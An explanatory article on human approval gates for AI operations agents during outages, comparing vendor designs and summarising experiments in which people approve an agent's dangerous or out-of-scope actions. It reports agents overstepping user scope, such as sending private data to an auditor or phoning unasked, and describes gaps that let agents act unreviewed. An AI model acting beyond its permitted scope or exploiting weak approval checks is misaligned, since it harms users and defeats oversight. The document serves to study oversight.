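# Human approval of fixes proposed by AI agents during incidents: escalation fatigue and rubber-stamping

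## What is an approval gate, and what is it supposed to catch?

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop until a person approves or rejects the action it proposes. Companies that run online services now put these gates in front of AI operations agents, which are programs that use large language models to investigate outages and propose repairs. The approver is usually the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond when something breaks. The gate relies on the approver to notice when the agent is about to do something useless or harmful. Whether they do depends on what they have to judge, how fast and how often.

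### On-call work and incidents

Web shops and payment systems run all night, so engineers take turns being reachable. Monitoring software measures each service continuously and raises an alert when something looks wrong. If the problem cannot wait, the alert becomes a page, which is a phone call or message to the engineer on duty. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping large services running), gives typical response times of 5 minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A service with a target of 99.99% availability may be down for about 13 minutes a quarter, so an engineer who takes 15 minutes to reach a laptop during an outage is too late to meet the target. Some teams have less time. An engineer who looked after part of Google's network recalled having three minutes after a page to be at a computer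 fixing the problem.

*Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto, Walcer and Yang, 2022) uses the word "incident" only for problems that are too big for one person and need an immediate, organised response. The ITIL vocabulary for IT services uses it more broadly, for any unplanned interruption or loss of quality, so a single service running short of memory counts as an incident.

The engineer's first duty in an incident is mitigation, which means stopping or reducing the harm to users before looking for the cause. Sachto and colleagues compare it to putting a bucket under a leaking roof before climbing up to find the hole. Some mitigations work for many kinds of outage, such as returning to the previous version of the software (a rollback), steering traffic away from a broken copy of the service, or adding capacity. Engineers call these generic mitigations, and according to an O'Reilly essay, their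 most important property is that people can use them without fully understanding the outage. Time to repair runs from when somebody learns of the problem to when the harm to users stops, which can be long before anyone fixes the cause. Sachto and colleagues report that an outage at Google lasts at least 20 to 30 minutes once it needs a human, which explains much of the appeal of handing the work to an agent.

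### A restart at 3:47 a.m.

Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a documentation page for its Azure SRE Agent, gives an example of an incident from alert to fix. At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on prod-api, a service with real customers. The agent acknowledges the alert, queries the monitoring data, and finds memory at 94% and climbing since 1:30. It checks the deployment history for a recent software release that might explain this and finds none. Its notes on past incidents show that a restart resolved a similar problem on 15 January 2026. It then posts a message recommending a restart, with those three pieces of evidence and two buttons, Approve and Deny. The engineer presses Approve. The agent restarts the service, measures memory again, finds 42%, and closes the incident.

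Until the buttons appear, the agent has only read logs and settings, which it does without asking because reading changes nothing. A restart changes the live system, and under the setting in this example, it requires a person's consent.

This is a vendor's illustration in which everything goes well, but its order of events is realistic. In Software Engineering Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, Yildiz, chief executive of the incident-response company iLert, said his company wants its agent to finish a diagnosis within four minutes so that it is ready when the engineer sits down. He explained that customers with a lot at stake usually acknowledge a page within two minutes, and an engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. needs perhaps two more to get to a laptop. He estimated that the same work takes 10 to 45 minutes by hand, and up to an hour in the worst cases.

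The engineer also used those minutes to look at the graphs. Someone who has spent twenty minutes reading the prod-api logs knows a good deal about the service by the time a restart comes up. The engineer who opens the laptop at 3:51 has only three lines of evidence, all chosen by the agent.

### Before, during or after the action

Microsoft's example puts the person before the action. Nothing happens to prod-api until somebody presses a button, and if nobody does, memory keeps climbing.

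A company can instead let the agent restart the service by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The watcher then needs a way to stop or undo the action, which Google's advice on preventing outages calls a "Big Red Button", and enough time to use it. A restart leaves very little time, because the service is already down by the time the watcher realizes the restart is a mistake. Shifting traffic in small steps over half an hour would leave more. Watching is also an awkward job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

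Or the person reads in a morning report that the agent restarted prod-api at 3:48 and memory fell to 42%. By then it is too late to stop the restart, but the person can change how the agent handles the next such alert.

Researchers have graded arrangements like these for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Approver is the fourth, one step short of full autonomy, so an approval gate may give people less control than they expect. The approver does not plan or edit, and hears from the agent only when it needs a sign-off or gets stuck. The observer can read the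 activity logs, but the only control is an emergency switch that stops everything the agent is doing. The paper also argues that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The restart supports this, since the same agent with the same evidence could ask first, act while someone watches, or act and report afterwards.

In practice, teams mix the arrangements. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, Nawaz Dhandala, whose company OneUptime sells monitoring software, said he would let an agent fix and ship on its own in a test environment but keep a human in the loop for production. In his set-up, the agent pages the engineer only after it has written the fix, so the engineer is woken only to review it.

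### An approval request and an unsolved incident

An agent also stops when it has run out of ideas. Both kinds of stop are escalations, because the agent puts a decision to a person instead of acting. Feng and colleagues group them together as blockers the agent cannot resolve alone, but they require different work from the engineer.

Suppose the agent had reported that memory was at 94%, that no recent release explained it, and that it had no fix to propose. The engineer would have to open the graphs. Such a report is close to what engineers mean when they escalate to each other. O'Reilly's *On-Call*, another chapter on Google's practice, lists escalating alongside diagnosing, mitigating and fixing as something an on-call engineer does with an incident. By contrast, an approval request already includes a proposed fix, so the engineer can finish by agreeing to it.

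If an engineer neglects an unsolved incident, it also stays open and somebody soon complains, whereas if they carelessly approve a proposal, the agent acts on it and the incident may well close. A team that reports a single escalation rate (the share of intended actions that the agent puts to a person) would benefit from counting unsolved incidents and approval requests separately.

### Telling a faulty proposal from a sound one

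A proposed fix is faulty if it would not help or would do harm. The approver has to tell faulty fixes from sound ones, and can err by approving a faulty one or by rejecting a sound one while the service gets worse.

A mitigation can be sound even if the agent hasn't found the root cause. For example, a restart that brings memory down for eight hours lets everybody sleep, even though it doesn't fix the underlying leak. Permanent changes deserve a stricter standard. Darin Pope, a host of DevOps Paradox, gave the example of an agent that responds to a crash caused by a missing value by adding a check for that value, without investigating why it was missing.

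The simplest way a proposal can go wrong is a wrong diagnosis. Memory on prod-api might be rising because a neighbouring service has slowed down and requests are piling up behind it. A restart would throw away the waiting requests, and the pile would start to grow again. The note from January does not rule this out, since it shows only that things improved after a restart once. Google warns its human engineers about the same shortcut, because it is very tempting to assume that the fourth alert in a week has the same outside cause as the first three. Agents can get stuck in a similar way. Yildiz said that when his company's agent is wrong, it has usually set off in a wrong direction, and that his team is still working on getting it to back out and start again.

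An agent can also diagnose the problem correctly but apply the fix to the wrong system. Yildiz described an incident at iLert in which the charts labelled "metrics" on customers' status pages stopped updating. "Metrics" could also refer to many other things at the company, including the database that stores measurements of iLert's own systems. An agent that restarted the wrong one would cause a little downtime without fixing the charts.

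A correct fix can still be badly timed. A restart that hardly anyone notices at 3:47 a.m. may cut off thousands of people at noon. A restart can also become unnecessary while the request waits for approval. If a memory-hungry job caused the alert and finished at 4:05 a.m., an engineer who approves the restart at 4:20 restarts a healthy service. Or the restart can come too early. Copes points out in *Debug production safely* that restarting a process clears its memory state, so an engineer who hopes to find the leak later should save that evidence first.

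An approval gate should also catch side effects wider than the proposal states. A sample request in Microsoft's *Run modes* warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, but the 3:47 request has no such warning. The iLert incident began with a fix that had wider effects than intended, though people applied it, not an agent. After a penetration test (an attack that a company orders on its own systems) exposed a weakness, the team added a network rule to stop the metrics service from reaching other internal systems. The rule was so broad that the service could no longer reach its own database. A reviewer who read only the rule's purpose would have approved it, because the purpose was good.

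The same difficulty applies to the restart. If a slow neighbour were the real cause, all three lines of evidence would still be true, so the agent's message could be identical. An approver who reads only the message, however carefully, cannot catch that fault. A rubber-stamp approval is one given without an examination that could have led to a rejection, so an approval given after careful reading can sometimes be a rubber stamp.

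### Two hundred proposals a month

A gate's catch rate, the share of faulty proposals that the approver rejects, measures how well it works. As a plausible example, suppose a team's agent makes 200 proposals a month, 10 of them faulty. For simplicity, assume the approvers never reject a sound proposal.

| | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals rejected | 9 | 2 |
| Faulty proposals carried out | 1 | 8 |
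| Approvals in the log | 191 | 198 |
| Share of proposals approved | 95.5% | 99% |
| Requests answered per faulty proposal stopped | about 22 | 100 |

Without a gate, the agent would carry out all 10. The weaker gate therefore prevents two bad actions a month but causes 200 interruptions.

The audit log shows a human approval for every action the agent took, including the eight harmful ones. The two teams' approval rates differ by only three and a half percentage points, and that gap is hard to interpret. Two rejections in a month could mean that the agent made two faulty proposals and the approvers caught both, or that it made ten and they missed eight. The log can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't mark faulty proposals that nobody recognised. Microsoft lists five fields for its agent's audit trail: the identity the agent used, the exact action, the time, the condition that led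 to it, and the result. None of them covers what the approver looked at before approving.

The result field helps only with faults that show up at once. For example, a restart that destroys the evidence of a leak still brings memory down to 42%. Teams also can't count on engineers to report afterwards whether the agent was right. Yildiz said iLert can measure exactly how long its agent takes to make a diagnosis but not whether the diagnosis was right, because that would require users to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and they don't, even when prompted.

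### Too many requests, too little scrutiny

An approval gate can fail because the agent sends too many requests or because the approver gives each one too little scrutiny. A team that receives 200 proposals a month has to review between six and seven a day. Google's handbook sets a ceiling of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because finding the cause of an incident, repairing it and writing it up takes about six hours. Reviewing a proposal is far less work, though one incident may produce several. Spending ten minutes checking each proposal would take 33 hours a month. At thirty seconds each, the reviews would take an hour and forty minutes, and a team can drift towards that without anyone deciding to stop checking.

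A high volume of requests also weakens scrutiny because reviewers learn that most proposals are sound. In the example, 190 of 200 are sound, so approving without looking turns out fine 95% of the time. Google reports a similar problem with alerts, saying that frequent low-priority ones tire engineers, who may then give serious ones too little attention. Sachto and colleagues illustrate the risk with alerts about failed backups, warning that if engineers simply close 95% of them, a real failure is much more likely to go unnoticed. Alerts are an imperfect comparison because closing one leaves the system as it was, whereas approving a proposal changes it. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues pose the open question of how to keep users involved enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping".

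Engineers can also check a proposed fix poorly when requests are rare. An agent that asks for approval once a month may still reach an engineer who woke up four minutes ago, remembers that a restart worked in January, and sees a tidy message with an approval button under it. Reducing the number of requests removes one cause of poor checking but doesn't help that engineer.

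## How do commercial incident-response agents ask for approval?

How often an engineer is asked for approval depends on the vendor and on a setting the customer may never have looked at. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, both sell an incident agent that can change live systems. Microsoft lets customers turn off approval for one kind of alert at a time. AWS's agent has been able to make changes only since August 2026, and a person must approve each one. Elastic, a search and monitoring company, offers an approval pause that customers build into their own automated workflows, so customers choose what the request contains.

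### Azure SRE Agent and its two defaults

The 3:47 a.m. restart came from Azure SRE Agent, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)*, Microsoft's documentation for the 2025 preview, begins by stating that any action the agent takes on a customer's behalf needs the customer's approval, but a few lines later it describes an Autonomous mode that needs none.

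The current product still has that mode. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a fix and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it carries out the fix and then reports what it did. As of October 2026, Microsoft calls Review "the default for new agents". On the same page, it lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which hold a customer's settings for handling particular kinds of incident. That default conflicts with Microsoft's recommendation to use Review for production incidents.

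Both defaults can hold because the agent-wide mode applies only to plans that have no mode of their own, and a plan that starts out as Autonomous presumably has one. An administrator who chose Review when creating the agent could then expect to be asked before each restart, but only get a report afterward. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation gives the same two defaults, but it contradicts itself by stating that users don't set run modes at the agent level and then explaining how to set one there. A team that wants approval for production incidents should set Review on each response plan and check that it took effect.

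A new agent is unlikely to restart anything unexpectedly, because it starts with read-only permission. If it tries to make a change without the necessary permission, it stops and asks a person for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. The risk comes later, when a team grants write access so that the agent can fix things and wrongly assumes that the Review default covers its response plans.

Setting the whole agent back to Review would also leave an existing Autonomous scheduled task running without approval, because each task keeps its own mode. Microsoft limits that mode only when someone creates the task. A standard user who creates one through the programming interface can't give it more freedom than the agent's mode allows, but an administrator can.

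### Which actions bring up the buttons

In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear for changes to Azure infrastructure. Microsoft's examples of commands that need approval include restarting a web app, resizing a virtual machine, and creating a role assignment, which gives someone access rights. The same two buttons appear for each command, although the decisions are very different.

The agent shows no approval buttons for emails, Teams messages or queries to outside data sources. Microsoft leaves those to the agent's reasoning and the instructions in the response plan. The agent can also start workflows in GitHub, which many teams use to deploy software. Microsoft's wording doesn't seem to count this as an Azure infrastructure operation, so a rollback done this way might reach production in Review mode without anyone pressing Approve. Customers can prevent this with Tool Access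 Policies, which set individual tools to allow, ask or deny and override the run mode.

Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve a proposed fix. An on-call engineer without the role can read the proposal but can't accept it, so a team has to give the role to everyone on the rota or be ready to wake someone who has it.

When the agent lacks permission for a command, administrators see a "Grant permissions" button in place of Approve. Pressing it makes the agent rerun the command with the administrator's own credentials, and the result is attributed to the administrator. The agent may have access to one group of resources and the administrator to many more, so this click can let the agent do something the team had deliberately not allowed.

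Microsoft has taken some decisions away from the approver. The agent never runs delete or remove commands, and it points people to the Azure portal for deletions. It also refuses every command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys, and it won't modify a resource that has a read-only lock. These blocks apply in both modes. They prevent some of the worst mistakes even when the approver is too tired to check carefully, but they depend on the type of command, so a restart that throws away a queue of waiting requests still goes to the approver as usual.

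### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS's DevOps Agent did not need an approval button at first, because a person or another program had to carry out the fixes it proposed. AWS (2025) announced the preview on 2 December 2025, saying that the agent investigates incidents and "guides teams to rapid resolution". At the time, AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions. The agent's main output was a mitigation plan, which listed specific actions to resolve the incident and included steps for checking that the fix worked and for undoing it.

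A post on an AWS blog acknowledged that someone "still has to read the findings, write the fix, test it, and deploy it." In the same post, AWS reported that customers and partners had seen up to 75% shorter repair times and 94% accuracy in finding root causes during the preview. This is a vendor's summary of favourable results. Even if the 94% figure is accurate, about six diagnoses in a hundred would be wrong, close to the one in twenty assumed in the earlier example of 200 monthly proposals.

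AWS's *Document history* dates the agent's general availability to 30 March 2026. On 27 July, according to AWS's product change log, *What's new*, mitigation proposals began to appear inside investigations, where engineers can refine them before applying them. On 25 August, AWS added directed actions, which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. The agent can read by default, but the customer must enable actions that create or modify resources.

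Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes the user guide's rule: "Every directed action requires operator approval." The customer first creates a role whose permissions limit what the agent can do in the account. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved. These credentials can include only actions on AWS's list of supported actions. AWS says its ready-made policy for the role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, is meant to allow "operator-approved mutations" (changes).

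Some requests fail even with approval. The agent refuses to delete resources. It also refuses to alter permissions boundaries, because those are among the controls that limit the agent itself. It won't start a server or function with a role attached, since that server or function could do things the agent can't.

Takayama tried the feature on two staged network faults. In the first, he removed the rule that let traffic reach a database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan to restore the rule, but it couldn't carry out the plan when he told it to. The role allowed the operation, but AWS's list of supported actions didn't include it. In the second, a network route was at fault. The agent asked for approval to create the route, Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered. The first test shows that a sensible plan can stall after the diagnosis, leaving the engineer to apply the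 fix by hand. The tests don't show how well people judge approval requests, because there were only two and Takayama already knew the cause of each fault.

The order of events also differs from Microsoft's example, where the approval button is already there when the engineer arrives. Takayama read the plan, told the agent to execute it, and only then saw an approval request. His best chance to catch a faulty plan was while reading it, before he decided to go ahead. An engineer who skips that reading and clicks Approve is only confirming their own instruction.

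It's less clear how much a single click can cover. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, describes the message that returns a decision, either approved or rejected, to the paused agent. An optional field records the button's text, and AWS gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as examples. The page doesn't define "broader". Takayama's test had a plain Approve button, so these labels may appear only on some requests. An approval that covered more than one operation would reduce interruptions, but it would also let through actions that nobody had looked at individually.

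AWS uses CloudTrail, its log of account activity, to link every approval and action to the operator who gave the approval. The audit fields that Microsoft lists for Azure SRE Agent include the agent's identity but not the approver's.

### Building a gate with Elastic or Wazuh

Elastic customers can add a step called waitForInput that pauses an automated workflow until an authorised reviewer fills in a form. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* describes a shop whose checkout fails because one machine holds out-of-date prices. The workflow collects the error logs, has an AI agent analyse them, and saves the analysis in a case file. It then requests approval to clear the price cache on checkout-worker-07. The request lists the target, the action, the expected effect and the number of matching errors in the last 30 minutes, and refers the reviewer to the case file for the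 analysis. The form requires only a yes or no, with space for optional notes.

Elastic's example workflow fixes the target and the action in advance. The agent only assesses whether they fit the evidence, and the workflow asks for approval whatever the agent concludes. If the agent decided that the cache had nothing to do with the failures, the reviewer would see the same question and would have to open the case to learn of the agent's doubts. The example is a demonstration with a simulated action, but anyone who copies it for real use should include the agent's conclusion in the request or stop the workflow when the conclusion is negative.

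By default, the step that waits for approval in Elastic's workflows has no time limit. Elastic's example limits the whole workflow to 30 minutes so that nobody approves a fix based on old evidence. Elastic tells customers never to treat silence as approval, and warns that a team with more than a few paused workflows needs a list of them, or requests will pile up unseen.

Wazuh, which makes security monitoring software, gives each environment a mode, as described in its *Changes and approvals*. In Manual mode, the agent's run suspends when the agent proposes a change, and an administrator can either approve and apply the change or dismiss it. The administrator can respond in the conversation with the agent or from a tab that lists every pending proposal across all environments. The agent's reasoning is closer at hand in the conversation than in the tab, which starts with the queue of proposals.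 Wazuh also records which mode was in force when the agent made its request.

| Product | Default | What one approval covers | Who approves | What the approver sees | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Review for a new agent, Autonomous for an incident response plan | One change to Azure infrastructure | SRE Agent Administrators | The action and the reason for it, with supporting evidence in the 3:47 example | The action waits |
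| AWS's DevOps Agent | Changes switched off | One operation on specific resources, though "Approve Broader" is a possible label | The operator | The mitigation plan, then a request to run the operation | The run stays paused |
| Elastic's Workflows | None, since the customer adds the pause | Every step that the workflow's author makes depend on a yes | Any authorised reviewer | Whatever the author includes | The workflow waits indefinitely unless the author sets a time limit |
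| Wazuh's agent in Manual mode | Mode set for each environment | One proposed change | An administrator | The proposed change and, in a distributed environment, the machine it would run on | The proposal stays pending |

### Moving from approval to autonomy

Microsoft presents Review partly as a trial period. It advises customers to start there and watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. It adds, "When you find patterns you're always approving, switch those specific triggers to Autonomous." This is appealing because waking an engineer to answer a question that always gets the same answer seems wasteful.

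A trial of two to four weeks may produce very few decisions, though. If the memory alert on prod-api fires twice a week, the team will see between four and eight proposals. If one proposal in twenty is faulty, a run of eight will contain no faulty ones about two times in three, so an attentive approver would probably approve them all, as would someone who had stopped checking the proposals.

Another weakness of Microsoft's advice is that the mode applies to the whole response plan, while the engineers have approved only one action, a restart. Microsoft promotes the agent as more flexible than a script because it might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. If a team switches the plan to Autonomous after approving eight restarts, the agent can also apply any other fix it chooses for that alert without asking, unless the team restricts it with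 narrower permissions or a tool policy.

Elastic sets a stricter condition. Its stages go from observing to recommending, then asking for approval, and finally running "the same action automatically for a proven incident class". Elastic warns against dropping approval just because a handful of runs succeeded. It tells teams to measure how often reviewers accept proposals, how long requests wait, whether the action ran, whether the service improved, and how often someone had to undo the change. The last three are more useful evidence because they depend on what happened to the service, not on whether anyone checked the proposal. Elastic sets no thresholds for these measures, so each team has to decide what counts as proven.

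AWS has no equivalent way to promote a directed action so that it runs without approval. A team that has approved the same route change fifty times must still approve it the next time. This prevents customers from promoting an action too early, but it also means they keep getting repetitive requests.

### How many teams allow autonomous action

In a May 2026 survey by the research firm Omdia, 81% of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America said they were using, piloting or planning to use AI agents in IT operations. *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reported the figure in TechTarget, which belongs to the same company as Omdia. The figure combines organisations already using agents with those only planning to, and it doesn't cover approval.

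In May 2026, Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, surveyed 330 IT professionals about how they use AI in networking decisions. Sixty per cent used it for recommendations, with automation that a person triggers by hand. Another 28.5% allowed autonomous actions, 10% took recommendations only, and 1.2% used AI only for alerts. Laliberte told TechTarget that when he had asked before, usually about 20% chose alerts, 60% recommendations and 20% autonomous action.

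The rise from about 20% to 28.5% suggests that more teams are letting AI act alone, but the comparison is rough because the latest survey splits recommendations into two groups, while the earlier figures are Laliberte's round summary of several surveys. His respondents were also answering about networks, which are only part of what an on-call engineer looks after. Each percentage counts people, so someone who lets an agent make one harmless change alone could be in the same group as someone who lets it run the whole network.

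In the same survey, 59.7% of respondents said the biggest barrier to autonomous action was trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and become comfortable with it.

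## How often do people approve an AI agent's bad actions?

The most direct evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. In the largest experiment, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among the agent's ordinary requests. In two smaller experiments, people caught roughly half of the bad requests. None of these experiments took place during an outage, but the testers faced the same decision as an on-call engineer: whether to let an agent carry out an action it has chosen.

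### One dangerous command per session

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would replace these prompts for most subscribers with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model decides whether each action may run. Anthropic published the experiment to support that change.

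A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. This is a catch trial, a faulty request planted to see whether the person rejects it.

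Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier would have allowed.

So the classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught about 5% of those. If a human had reviewed every command the classifier let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Companies often keep a human approver to catch what the automation misses, but these testers would have added almost nothing in that role.

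The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The early rate matters more for an on-call team. Even testers who had answered few prompts let about five out of six dangerous commands through, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low number for human review, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without stopping. The company released a summary of the experiment without the list of planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) readily believed that people stop checking when an agent keeps asking for approval. He noted that the classifier still lets 11% through,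 and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

It's also unclear whether the testers were developers. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced. A developer should recognise a destructive command on sight. If many of the testers weren't developers, some of the 910 approvals came from people who read the command but didn't understand it, which is a different problem from not reading it.

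The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that a command in somebody else's test environment couldn't do much damage. But people who know they're being evaluated usually try harder.

With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven reads everything carefully or every tester reads carefully about one time in seven. In the first case, a team could improve its approval gate by choosing careful approvers.

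The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Testers who approve prompts without reading them get through more in an hour, so they may have made up a larger share of the group that reached 50. Part of the decline would then come from a change in who was left, rather than from testers becoming less careful. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group. A better experiment would have every tester answer 60 prompts, with the dangerous one randomly placed fifth or fifty-fifth.

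Anthropic also leaves out how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Rejecting everything would catch every dangerous command, so a catch rate means little without this number. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does give it for an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, worse than the classifier's 11% miss rate on the planted commands. Some of the 52 cases were found because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch a real one. The sample can't show how often, because it excludes cases nobody noticed.

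These doubts are serious enough that we shouldn't assume the 13.6% catch rate holds for people in general. But the true rate would have to be much higher to protect a production database adequately.

### Two experiments in which people caught more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action approved 96 of the 238 out-of-scope requests, or about 40%.

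The catch rate depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About a third approved buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Some of the phone call approvals were probably deliberate, since the call does little harm. The bad actions in this experiment were also milder than those in Anthropic's.

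Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 unpaid volunteers on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked safe on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private.

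Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, or 55%. Another 20, who saw a screen showing the history and consequence of each action, approved 24.2%. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and the percentages are rough because each group had only 20 people.

| Experiment | Approvers | Bad requests | Bad requests caught | Legitimate requests approved |
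|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 91.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | About 60% | 94.1% |

People caught a much larger share of bad requests in the two experiments where such requests were common. Someone who finds that every second or third request is wrong will start looking for the next one. We can't be sure that rarity caused the difference, because the people, the tasks and the kinds of fault also differed. But no team would keep an operations agent that was wrong half the time, so approvers will see mostly sound proposals, as they did with Claude Code.

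### Why 97% approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping

Records of real use are more common than experiments but harder to interpret. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to the August post. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

That may be true, but the figure has the same weakness as the audit log in the example of 200 monthly proposals, because nobody has marked which commands were bad. The company acknowledges that most of the prompts are for routine, harmless commands, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

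The 3% rejection rate isn't a measure of users' vigilance either, because most rejections probably have other causes, such as a user changing their mind or preferring to do the step another way. Suppose users rejected only the commands they recognized as dangerous, and recognized them as rarely as the testers did in the planted-command experiment. About 22% of all commands would then have to be dangerous to produce a 3% rejection rate, which is hard to believe.

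Users reject far more often when the agent asks about something larger. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a task, and users reject 39% of these plans. So people who approve nearly every command are able to refuse the agent. Users can have an opinion about a plan, and they see plans far less often than commands. But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user found a fault, since a workable plan may not be what they wanted.

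The pattern is similar in code review. A coding agent often submits finished work as a pull request, a bundle of changes that a human reviews before it becomes part of the software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Most of the other reviews ended in comments, not an outright request for changes.

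Even the later figure is less than half of 97%. But as approvals rose, the number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so reviewers seem to have been making less effort. They weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and they concede that it may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

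### Users who arrange not to be asked

The 97% also excludes commands covered by allow-rules, which users write to let a whole class of commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any code in a general-purpose language such as Python. It treats the two as practically equivalent because a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

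In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

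Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong. The interruption figures fit this interpretation, but they don't show that users caught the agent's mistakes. In 32% of cases people interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

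*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study's own text as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default in Claude Code, so part of the rise may come from users learning to change the settings to what they had always wanted. The sample also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February. If such heavy users were more permissive from the start, comparing them with beginners would overstate how much any one person changes.

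Interrupting an agent works well in coding, where someone who sees it edit the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but an unwanted restart can't be stopped in time or undone.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Unrequested harm at level 7 or above occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

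Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't explain what made the pipeline flag a session. The shares could therefore differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, if each mode had the same number of sessions and 10 in each did serious harm, but the pipeline flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline could plausibly flag auto mode more often, for example if it counted dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocked.

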